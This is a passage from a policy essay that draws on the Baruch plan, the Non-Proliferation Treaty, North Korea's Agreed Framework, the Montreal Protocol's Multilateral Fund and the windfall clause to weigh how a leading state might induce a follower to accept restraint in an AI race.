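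Others blame the American terms, especially Baruch's. His tone and his fixation on the veto did make it easier for the Soviets to refuse. But *Pravda* objected mainly to the plan's stages, and a version without Baruch's additions would probably have drawn the same objection. The consultants' gentler plan also had the United States give up its bombs last and set no date for it to stop making them.

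American sincerity is harder to judge, since people in the same government wanted different things. The consultants believed in their plan. In Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, Truman was interested at first, but by the middle of 1946 he and his administration had largely given up on agreement and, like the Soviets, were negotiating for propaganda purposes. At least one historian thinks Baruch designed his proposal as a propaganda ploy. Baruch may also have meant the offer but been content to see it refused, since Groves's estimate that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb would have made refusal seem to do little harm.

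News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned many Americans against sharing anything, though historians disagree about how far it changed policy. The spying also reduced the value of what the United States had to offer. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on information from inside the bomb project, so Moscow was getting, without making concessions, some of the know-how that Baruch was holding back for the last stage. The Americans also gave some of it away themselves when they published an official account of the project shortly after Hiroshima. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation.

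The United States and the Soviet Union had many other reasons to distrust each other, including quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran. It is hard to count distrust and the order of the plan's stages as separate causes of its failure, because the order mattered only as long as each side doubted that the other would complete the later stages.

### What the monopoly was worth

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was overdetermined, meaning that several causes might each have been enough on their own. Better-informed American policy would probably not have saved it. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, or perhaps Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945. They also warn against drawing many lessons from the outcome of a single case, and recommend studying how the people involved made their decisions.

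Those decisions suggest that even a very large lead may give a state little leverage. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more cooperative, but by late 1945 he could see that it was not doing so. The United States had few bombs, poor information about targets and a public tired of war. Threatening to race ahead would have meant little, because the Soviet Union was already racing.

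The monopoly also made a fair exchange harder to design. Zaidi and Dafoe think a symmetrical deal would have been easier to find if the two sides had been roughly equal in both nuclear and conventional forces. This counts against the advice to make an offer while the lead is long, when the two sides have the least similar things to give up. But waiting also had a drawback, because the world went from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. An early offer may need to include an immediate concession by the leading state, such as a halt to production during the survey. Neither Baruch nor the consultants proposed such a halt, so there is no way to know whether it would have helped.

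Nuclear weapons are also an imperfect guide to AI. Governments owned the bomb and its factories, while private companies are building most of the world's AI. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more bombs are of little use to a state once it can reliably retaliate, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being an advantage. A follower in AI might therefore be even less willing than Stalin to settle for second place. It might also be more frightened of the technology, and we can learn very little from the events of 1946 about how such a follower would respond to a generous offer.

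## Civilian nuclear technology in exchange for giving up weapons

In 1946 the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under international ownership, but the plan failed. Two decades later, it and the Soviet Union agreed to a more modest trade. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons.

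### How civilian help became part of the treaty

The superpowers originally offered nothing in exchange. By the end of 1966 they had agreed on a ban on spreading weapons technology, which would have permanently divided the world into countries with the bomb and countries without it. Some countries without the bomb could have built one within a few years, and they wanted guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology before they would sign. Washington and Moscow began revising the draft in the second half of 1967 to win them over (Stafford and Trager, *The IAEA Solution*, 2022). Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty now commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

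The disarmament promise has no deadline, and nobody can enforce it. Washington and Moscow did cut their deployed arsenals to about 6,000 warheads each under a 1991 treaty. But the Quincy Institute notes that the agreements limiting existing arsenals have ended with no replacements in sight.

Scholars disagree about whether the civilian help was given in exchange for renouncing weapons. Dane Swango argues that in 1968 the United States had no commitment to help countries that renounced weapons, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise of help was essential to getting the treaty accepted. Both can be right, because a promise can win signatures even if the supplier doesn't later tie its help to compliance. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation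 signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers mostly helped their allies and their enemies' enemies, and he saw very little sign that concern about the spread of weapons guided them.

### India's "peaceful" explosion

In 1955 Canada agreed to build a 40-megawatt research reactor for India, which promised to use the reactor and its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Canada supplied half of the first uranium fuel. The United States supplied the other half, along with the heavy water the reactor needed. Canada also paid $9.5 million of the roughly $17 million cost as foreign aid. *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canadian reactor sales, notes that the design came from a Canadian reactor built to produce plutonium for American weapons.

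In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that contained plutonium from this reactor. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, and since it had never signed the NPT, it had not broken the treaty. Whether it had broken its promise to Canada depended on what "peaceful" meant. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that India had insisted on its freedom to use the technology for "any peaceful purposes", including explosives, and that by 1968 Canada was worried that India might be developing a device. The United States held that a peaceful explosive would amount to a weapons capability. Because the original agreement had only minimal safeguards, Canada could do little about its suspicions. It could withhold future help, but the reactor was already running and operated until 2010.

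After 1974, suppliers made their help depend much more strictly on restraint than they had when countries first signed the NPT. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for exports. In 1978 the United States began to require that countries buying its nuclear technology accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities, including any that other suppliers had built, and the Group adopted the same rule in 1992. Rebecca Gibbons, whom Stafford and Trager cite, found that this stricter policy persuaded some countries to join the NPT.

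Exceptions weaken this bargain. In 2006 President George W. Bush struck a deal to restore civilian nuclear trade with India, which still had its weapons and still hadn't joined the NPT. A rival that is behind in AI could conclude that if it holds out long enough, it will get the benefits without the restraint.

### Whether India was typical

India is only one case, but two studies have found broader links between civilian nuclear help and weapons programmes. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), which analysed the same period and a similarly large set of agreements, found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of seemingly innocuous help, such as training scientists. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) examined the IAEA's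 technical assistance since 1972 and found a substantial link between seeking weapons and receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the series of steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel. This is awkward for the treaty because the IAEA also checks that countries keep their promise not to build weapons.

Correlations like these may arise partly because governments that already want a bomb ask for civilian help as a first step. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Kroenig's own research concerns a narrower class of "sensitive" help, meaning bomb designs and technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel (reprocessing).

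The most detailed challenge came from Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes in each year from 1954 to 2000 and counted how often they began to pursue nuclear weapons. The result depends on what counts as a programme:

| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting to pursue weapons, with a programme | Without one |
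|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

The 0.51% rests on about four weapons programmes. One of them was Iran's, which began while work on the country's power reactor was suspended. Without Iran, the difference is no longer close to statistical significance. After Miller controlled for income and industrial capacity, countries with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of starting to pursue weapons in a given year, but this estimate was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. Countries start weapons programmes so rarely, though, that a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

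Energy programmes did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Of the nine countries that pursued weapons while they had an energy programme, four succeeded (44%), compared with three of the eight that had none (37.5%). With so few cases, one doubtful classification can noticeably change these rates. If North Korea, which briefly had power reactors under construction, is counted as having had an energy programme, the rates become 50% with a programme and 28.5% without.

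Miller gives two reasons why a nuclear energy programme might restrain a country from building weapons even as it improves the country's technical skills. Foreign suppliers and inspectors make a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and sanctions hurt more when a country's power stations depend on imports. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Governments that want to avoid notice may do better without an energy programme. Israel had none when it secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help.

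These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Miller left out research reactors, so his results are weak evidence about transfers like Canada's to India. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than twenty countries in his data signed one on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Help is probably safer when the recipient has to keep coming back for fuel and parts than when it leaves behind skills or an independent supply of plutonium, though this doesn't mean that all power stations are safe or all research reactors dangerous.

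Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit. Fuhrmann found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but countries that don't want a bomb are also more likely to sign. American security guarantees and pressure mattered too.

### A model of the same trade in an AI race

Stafford and Trager's 2022 draft uses a game between two states to examine whether a similar exchange could work in AI. The leading state starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which reduces its payoff by 1. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ. An accident reduces both states' payoffs by λ.

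Each discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of producing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. In every later period, the winner gains τ and the loser loses κ. An ordinary discovery is worth α per period to the leader if only the leader has made it, and α/2 to each state if both have it. At the end of each period, the leader can share as many of its discoveries as it likes.

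Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, the deal ends for good and both are free to race. The follower gives up its chance of winning but gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. The leader is sure to win, and both avoid the accidents that the follower would have caused.

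In the model, a long lead makes this bargain easier if ordinary discoveries are worth little, because a follower with little hope of winning then has little to give up. If discoveries are worth more, the follower will keep doing research however far behind it is, and the leader's willingness to share may depend on its fear of losing, which fades as its lead grows. A deal then requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

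In one of their examples, ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1, α is 0.9, τ is 1, κ is 4 and the discount factor is 0.95. Each period of research causes each state 0.25 in expected accident damage. A deal is possible only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead, because the follower prefers to race when the gap is one and the leader prefers to stop sharing when it is three or more.

By a rough calculation, a discovery that the follower makes for itself is worth 0.45 in every later period, or 8.55 in today's terms. With a 40% chance of success, the follower gains 3.42 on average from a period of research and loses 1.25, including accidents, so it will not stop its research on its own. A leader that withholds one discovery also gains 8.55, and loses only about 2.7 from the accidents that the follower would then cause. The leader will therefore withhold the discovery unless it has a real chance of losing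 the race.

Higher stakes can therefore help sustain sharing. If κ falls from 4 to 1, the leader would rather stop sharing, whatever the gap, because it no longer fears losing enough to continue. But discoveries don't take a fixed number of months, so we can't use the example to judge whether a seven-month lead is too long or too short.

Stafford and Trager also considered a leader that pays money instead. The gap then widens over time, because the leader keeps making discoveries and the follower makes none. If the follower would eventually find racing hopeless, the leader could stop paying at that point. The follower can see this coming and will start racing sooner, so the leader has no reason to keep paying up to then, and the deal can unravel back to the first payment. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the follower close enough to threaten a race. The two cafés in the opening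 example failed to agree because the payment would have made the smaller one a stronger competitor. Here, that same strength is what stops the leader from breaking its word. (Money does work better than technology under some of the model's assumptions.)

Monitoring does not have to be perfect. If the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful, secret research may not be worthwhile for the follower. If the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can hand over discoveries one at a time on a fixed schedule. But after a run of bad luck, the leader may have none left to hand over, and the follower can't tell this from cheating.

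The model has a serious gap for a leader worried about alignment. The follower stops while the leader continues towards the breakthrough, which the model assumes will benefit whoever reaches it first. A restraint agreement would have to bind the leader too. Sharing might also make the follower less cautious by making it more capable. Using a companion model, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a follower that is not very capable holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

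Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in the NPT. They argue that the superpowers offered help because several countries were close to building a bomb, and that most others accepted because they were not too close. This is plausible, but security guarantees also influenced both groups, so the treaty only loosely supports the model.

### The freeze in North Korea

With the Agreed Framework of 1994, the United States tried to stop a single country, North Korea, from pursuing nuclear weapons by promising it supplies over many years. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. The agency concluded that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs by then. Under the Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States agreed to arrange construction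 of two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. The two governments also promised to move towards normal relations.

The inducements suited the purpose fairly well. North Korea burned the oil, so it kept needing more. Light-water reactors run on enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import or produce in a plant that would attract suspicion. It could also restart its old reactor if the supplies stopped, so each side kept some leverage over the other.

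The deal collapsed after October 2002, when American officials confronted North Korea about a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is another way to make material for a bomb. The following month, the international consortium supplying the oil suspended shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

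The United States said North Korea broke the deal by pursuing uranium enrichment, a second route to the bomb, while accepting benefits for freezing the first. The Framework required North Korea to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment, and American officials who visited the North said officials there had admitted to having an enrichment programme.

North Korea denied making that admission and said the United States had defaulted first. According to Miller, construction of the first reactor began only in 2002, a year before the target date for the whole project. Relations were still far from normal. Washington had promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, yet in January 2002 President Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". In this account, the United States had never properly kept the agreement, and the end of the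 oil shipments caused its final collapse.

Both accounts have some support. North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant in 2010, which makes the charge of a secret programme more credible but doesn't show how far the programme had got by 2002. The delays were also real, and each side could treat the other's failures as a reason to hedge. The oil cut-off punished North Korea for enriching uranium, but it also removed the main reason to keep the plutonium freeze, which had lasted for eight years. Stafford and Trager's model has the same all-or-nothing penalty, which works well as long as nobody has to impose it. Washington might have preserved more of the agreement by delaying the reactors and continuing the oil for as long as inspectors could confirm the freeze, though it would then have been supplying a government it believed was cheating.

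### Reactors and safety devices in AI

A reactor is useful in itself, but it also gives its owner trained staff and a possible source of plutonium. The closest equivalents in AI are chips for training models, a copy of a strong coding model, and training for research engineers. All three have plenty of harmless uses, but they also shorten the path to a frontier model.

A leader could instead let followers use its models remotely without learning how they work, a possibility Stafford and Trager mention. This would be like selling electricity rather than reactors. But remote access reveals more about the underlying technology than electricity does, because followers can use distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of the leader's.

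Some nuclear safety devices, such as the coded lock that stops a crew from arming a warhead without orders, lower the risk of an accident without making the warhead more powerful. In the early 1960s the United States shared some basic nuclear safety techniques with the Soviet Union, but more complex ones are harder to share because explaining them can reveal how the weapon works. The AI counterparts include tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for containing agents during those tests, and protection against the theft of models. Alignment techniques are only partly comparable, since they also improve the product.

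Help of this second kind is the safest to give, but followers are unlikely to accept much restraint in return. If a leading state has to offer something closer to a reactor, it will need a way to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. Nuclear inspectors can measure physical quantities. Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026) stresses that traditional power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons need about 90%. Civilian and military plutonium are harder to distinguish, and the IAEA treats almost all plutonium as usable in weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. But inspectors can still weigh it, and they treat eight kilograms as a significant quantity.

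AI has no comparable threshold. The same chips can run a hospital's software or train a frontier model. The nearest equivalent to a kilogram of nuclear material is the amount of computing power a developer uses, so later proposals to supply AI chips on similar terms focus on where the chips are and how they are used. India's promise to use its reactor peacefully was worth little without that kind of check. Inspectors monitored North Korea's freeze, but they watched only the plutonium, and an AI agreement that counts only declared chips would have the same weakness.

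## The Montreal Protocol: paying poorer countries to join

Rich countries could pay poorer ones to join the Montreal Protocol of 1987 without arming a rival. Equipment for making refrigerators without ozone-depleting chemicals does not help a country build a bomb, whereas a nuclear reactor may. The treaty protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It mainly restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and halons, which put out fires. At first it required members only to return to their 1986 level of CFC use and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

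By the summer of 1990 the treaty had about 60 members, which produced and consumed over 90% of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). About a hundred other members of the United Nations had stayed out, including China and India, which together had over a third of the world's people. India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. A country that stayed out could keep using the cheaper chemicals and still benefit as others repaired the ozone layer. If enough countries did so, their growing use would eventually cancel out the members' cuts.

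### Extra time and a trade ban

The 1987 treaty, as set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, let a developing country make every cut ten years later than rich countries as long as it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. This limit was generous to large countries. For China, with over 1.1 billion people, it came to roughly 340,000 tonnes a year. But developing countries saw it as a limit on their growth, and one delegate complained in 1990 that CFC quotas had forced his country to turn investors away.

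Countries that stayed out also faced trade restrictions. Under the 1987 rules, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in January 1989. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-members either. Members would also draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-members.

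Brack, in a study of these trade rules, notes that a country outside the treaty could escape the restrictions by showing that it was keeping to the treaty's limits anyway. The restrictions were meant to bring countries into the treaty and to stop factories from moving to countries outside it. The negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

### A fund that grew as countries joined

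After three years, the Montreal Protocol had still not brought in China or India. In June 1990 its members met in London and agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000 and to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries would pay poorer ones to comply. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, told the meeting that the treaty would mean little without such incentives. The United States had recently dropped its opposition to the fund, under pressure from Margaret Thatcher among others. Chris Patten, the meeting's British chairman, said this removed "a major obstacle" (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

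The Fund would start with $160 million for three years, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* allowed for up to $80 million more as countries joined. Chinese delegates estimated that complying would cost China about $40 million over that period, close to Tolba's estimate. Individual donors also made conditional offers, such as Thatcher's promise of at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

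China joined on 14 June 1991, which meant raising the Fund's budget to $200 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). India joined in 1992, and that December a British minister described a $240 million fund, according to Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament. Donors had pledged about $53 million for 1991, but the Fund had received only $12.7 million by June of that year.

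### How the Fund calculates a payment

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* promised that the Fund would meet "all agreed incremental costs". An incremental cost is the extra amount a country has to spend because of the treaty. The list in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* includes new equipment, patents, retraining and, for a limited period, the higher running costs of substitutes. Under the annex, assessors are to choose the most cost-effective option, account for savings and avoid double counting.

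Suppose, for example, that a refrigerator factory uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year, and its owner wants to add a production line while the workshop is closed for conversion.

| Item | Cost to the factory | Incremental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for the substitute, at the same capacity | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Patents and licences | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Retraining | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Dearer chemicals: $200,000 a year for two years | $400,000 | $400,000 |
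| Material saved by the new process: $50,000 a year for two years | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Extra production line | $400,000 | $0 |
| Total | $1,780,000 | $1,380,000 |

The Fund would pay $1.38 million, or $13.80 for each kilogram of CFCs that the factory used in a year. The owner would pay for the extra line, which has nothing to do with the treaty. Much of the argument would be about the Fund covering the substitute's extra cost for only two years. If the substitute remained more expensive for five years, the factory would pay the extra cost for the last three. The owner also knows the true costs better than the Fund does and gains by exaggerating them.

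This formula sets the side payment close to the least that a country should accept. The country has its compliance costs covered and benefits from a healthier ozone layer, but it gets no share of what everyone else gains. If donors had paid whatever each country could extract, China and India would probably have received far more.

### Who controls the money

Before the London meeting, developing countries had asked for more say over spending. They got seven of the 14 seats on the Fund's Executive Committee, with developed countries holding the other seven and the chair alternating between the two groups every year. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority from each group. With everyone voting, four members of either group can therefore block a decision. The committee must approve any project above $500,000, and countries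 can appeal to it over decisions on smaller ones.

Recipients have real control over how the Fund spends its money, but they can't make donors pay. As some protection, a developing country that believes it has received too little money or technology to comply can take the matter to the other members, as Patten explained in Hansard (1990). He also admitted that governments could not guarantee technology transfers, because private companies owned the technology.

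### Spending and results

The Fund had paid out about $900 million when developing countries began to freeze their CFC use at the end of the 1990s, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. The UN Environment Programme put the total provided by 2014 at over $3 billion. Later budgets have probably brought it well above $4 billion. They include a record $965 million for 2024–2026, a figure from KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

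In November 2026 the members agreed in Kigali on $695 million for 2027–2029. Only $360 million is new money, and the other $335 million comes from earlier budgets (the Ozone Secretariat). The treaty's expert panel had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, as allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* reported during the talks. The agreed total is little more than half the lower estimate, though the Secretariat calls it adequate.

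The treaty's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Rich countries had stopped using almost all CFCs by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. In 1990 Patten told Parliament that under the original limits, chlorine in the atmosphere would rise from 3.5 parts per billion to about 5.9 by 2040. He expected the London limits to bring it down to about 3 by then.

The members have since applied the same method to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the Fund has approved $174.5 million for 91 countries' first HFC plans, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

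### Why the countries joined

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, thinks the payments and the trade ban worked because the treaty combined them. In *Environment and Statecraft*, he assumes that states usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to change their incentives. Most environmental treaties do little to change what states do, and he counts the Montreal Protocol among the few exceptions.

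An example with invented numbers shows how the two instruments support each other. Suppose complying costs a country 10, and it gains 4 from the ozone protection its own cuts provide. It will stay out, since joining would leave it 6 worse off. Suppose members also ban trade with non-members, which would cost the country 12 if all its trading partners were members and proportionately less if only some were. It will then join once more than half its trade is with members. If the members also pay it 3 to join, it will do so once more than a quarter of its trade is with them.

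Payments therefore help most at the beginning, when there are too few members for the ban to hurt countries outside the agreement. Each country that joins then makes it more costly for the rest to stay out. The ban also reduces how much donors have to pay, because it leaves any country that refuses to join worse off.

A threatened trade ban also has to be believable, which is difficult because the ban hurts the countries that impose it. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack both credibility and legitimacy. Members of the Montreal Protocol had a selfish reason to enforce their ban. Without it, manufacturers could have moved abroad and sold the same chemicals back to them. The Fund probably also made the ban look fairer, because it is hard to justify punishing a poor country for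 staying out if rich countries won't help it pay to comply.

Another explanation for the treaty's success is that protecting the ozone layer was worth far more to rich countries than it cost them. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the benefits would exceed $1.3 trillion even if it acted alone, mostly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. This explains why the United States would cut its own use, and why it might pay others to do the same. It doesn't explain why India joined, since India had much less money and more urgent problems.

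Substitutes also turned out to be cheaper and easier to find than many had feared, though the treaty helped to create them. In 1990 Patten still listed uses that had no tested alternative, including halons in aircraft. A year later his deputy David Trippier reported that limits on supply had pushed industry to find new ways of cleaning, blowing foam and preserving food. Durwood Zaelke, who heads an environmental institute, argues similarly in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* that binding schedules let manufacturers know when the market for the old chemicals would shrink, so it made sense to invest in new ones.

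The chemical industry's interests also helped. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, began to support international limits in 1986. A ban would create a market for patented substitutes, and at the London meeting some delegates worried that a few companies would make "exorbitant profits". The prospect of these profits gave producers a good reason to stop fighting the treaty, but it also gave developing countries, which would have to buy the substitutes, a reason to hold out for money.

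The timing suggests that payments mattered a great deal to China and India. Neither joined while the only inducements were extra time and the threat of a trade ban. At the end of the London meeting, India's delegate said the amended text met many of her country's concerns, and she and China's delegate promised to recommend it at home. But the ban was also becoming more costly. Inside Climate News reports that India joined when payments were on offer and its potential export market was shrinking. Because the payments were introduced at about the same time as the ban became more costly, we can't tell from these two cases how much each contributed.

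South Korea, in partial contrast, had already passed laws to restrict the chemicals by June 1991, though it was still outside the treaty and had no promise of money. It did so despite warning that deep cuts could cause serious unemployment, and its delegate cited concern for the environment. The trade ban may well have contributed too, because countries that kept to the limits could avoid the ban without joining the treaty.

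### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas used to make insulating foam, and members had reported almost no production since 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that someone was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres, together with readings from Hawaii, pointed to eastern Asia as the source.

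The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies in ten provinces acknowledged using CFC-11. In 2019 Matt Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues narrowed down the source with measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island. Concentrations there jumped when the wind had passed over certain areas, and the researchers used weather models to trace the air's path. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40% of the global increase.

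The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem, but it also inspected factories and closed illegal plants. In 2021 two teams of scientists reported that emissions worldwide and from eastern China had fallen sharply, to about their level before the increase. The other members never imposed trade restrictions on China. Publicity and the Chinese government's enforcement seem to have been enough, perhaps because the government had little to gain from the illegal foam trade.

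Outsiders caught the violation without needing permission to enter a factory, although it took them about five years. They might not have located it if the sources had been far from the islands. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman also note that emissions of another controlled gas, HCFC-141b, rose between 2017 and 2021. At Kigali in 2026, the members discussed a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, and the larger amounts that scientists measure. They encouraged countries to share data voluntarily but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

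### Paying countries that hold out

If a country gets money by staying out of a treaty, others may learn to do the same. China and India stayed out until the rich countries had agreed to pay, and a proposal in London to give special help to developing countries outside the treaty would have given countries more reason to wait. The United States and other donors were aware of this danger, and one major contributor insisted that the Fund should not be a precedent for other negotiations, but a year later Malaysia's delegate suggested that it could be a model.

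Several features of the Fund limited the reward for waiting. Developing countries that had joined early, such as Mexico, were eligible on the same terms as China. The Fund based payments on costs, so a country could not simply set its own price. The rules also allowed cut-off dates, which can stop owners from building a plant just to be paid for closing it.

These safeguards have limits. In 2013 the Executive Committee agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end its production of HCFCs, which had replaced some CFCs but also damage the ozone layer. *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (ACHR News, 2013) reports that the plan included closing idle factories. Paying to close them makes some sense because they could reopen, but a government that expects such payments has less reason to prevent surplus factories.

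India's experience shows the opposite danger, that donors may delay or reduce their payments once a country has joined and lost much of its bargaining power. Sharma (1995), in *The phase continues*, wrote that India had expected about $2 billion and had so far received just over $10 million, while rich countries were trying to ban its exports of the chemicals to other developing countries. India hoped to get the $2 billion over the whole phase-out, so comparing the two figures overstates the shortfall. A follower in AI that knows this history might demand more money in advance.

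### Which of these conditions AI shares

An AI agreement could combine the same two instruments by paying members from AI profits and denying chips to non-members. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so the countries that control them could put non-members at a disadvantage, much as the large CFC markets did. Leading states also face the problem Patten described with privately owned technology.

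Governments began in 1987 with modest cuts and tightened them as evidence of harm grew. By 1990 delegates generally agreed that the data left no doubt about the danger. AI researchers have no comparable measurement of the risk from misaligned systems, but a restraint agreement could also start with mild limits and fixed dates for reviewing them.

AI most clearly lacks a substitute. A company that gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators, but a developer that gives up training a more powerful model has no other product that does the same work. The comparison would be closer if alignment research produced methods that made powerful models safe at a modest extra cost. A leader could then pay for the additional tests, security and computing power that a follower needed, and an auditor could check these incremental costs. The follower would also give up its chance of winning the AI race, but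 nobody can calculate what that chance is worth.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol were not competing for dominance. India's refrigerators didn't threaten the United States, so paying India did not create the commitment problem that worries a leading state in AI. The analogy is closer for countries that mainly want to use AI, and compensation might be enough to get them to accept safety rules. The analogy is weakest for China, the follower that matters most to the United States, because China is also a rival for power.

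Ozone protection could also tolerate delays and violations. Poorer countries could take ten extra years because their use was small and the damage built up gradually. Several years of illegal CFC-11 emissions slowed the ozone layer's recovery but didn't prevent it. A follower seven months behind the leader can't have a ten-year exemption from limits on frontier AI. If a single system could cause a catastrophe, discovering a violation five years later would be too late. Inspectors would also need another way to detect violations, since a secret training run releases no distinctive gas that a neighbouring country can measure.

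## The windfall clause and promises to share the benefits of AI

The Multilateral Fund paid the known cost of giving up CFCs, but nobody can say how much a developer's chance of winning the AI race is worth. Developers could get around this by promising now to share their gains later, when everyone can see how large they are. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous by historical standards. They were mainly worried about mass unemployment and extreme inequality, but the clause could also slow a race, since a company that would keep less of the profits may have less reason to cut corners to win.

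### What a company would owe

Under the clause, a company's payment depends on its yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues use as an illustration work like tax brackets. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company makes a profit of $5 trillion:

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Amount in this bracket | Payment |
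|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $4 trillion | $800 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5 trillion | $809 billion |

The company gives away about 16% of its profit. In 2020 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1%. The 1% rate is there partly to get companies used to paying, because a company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

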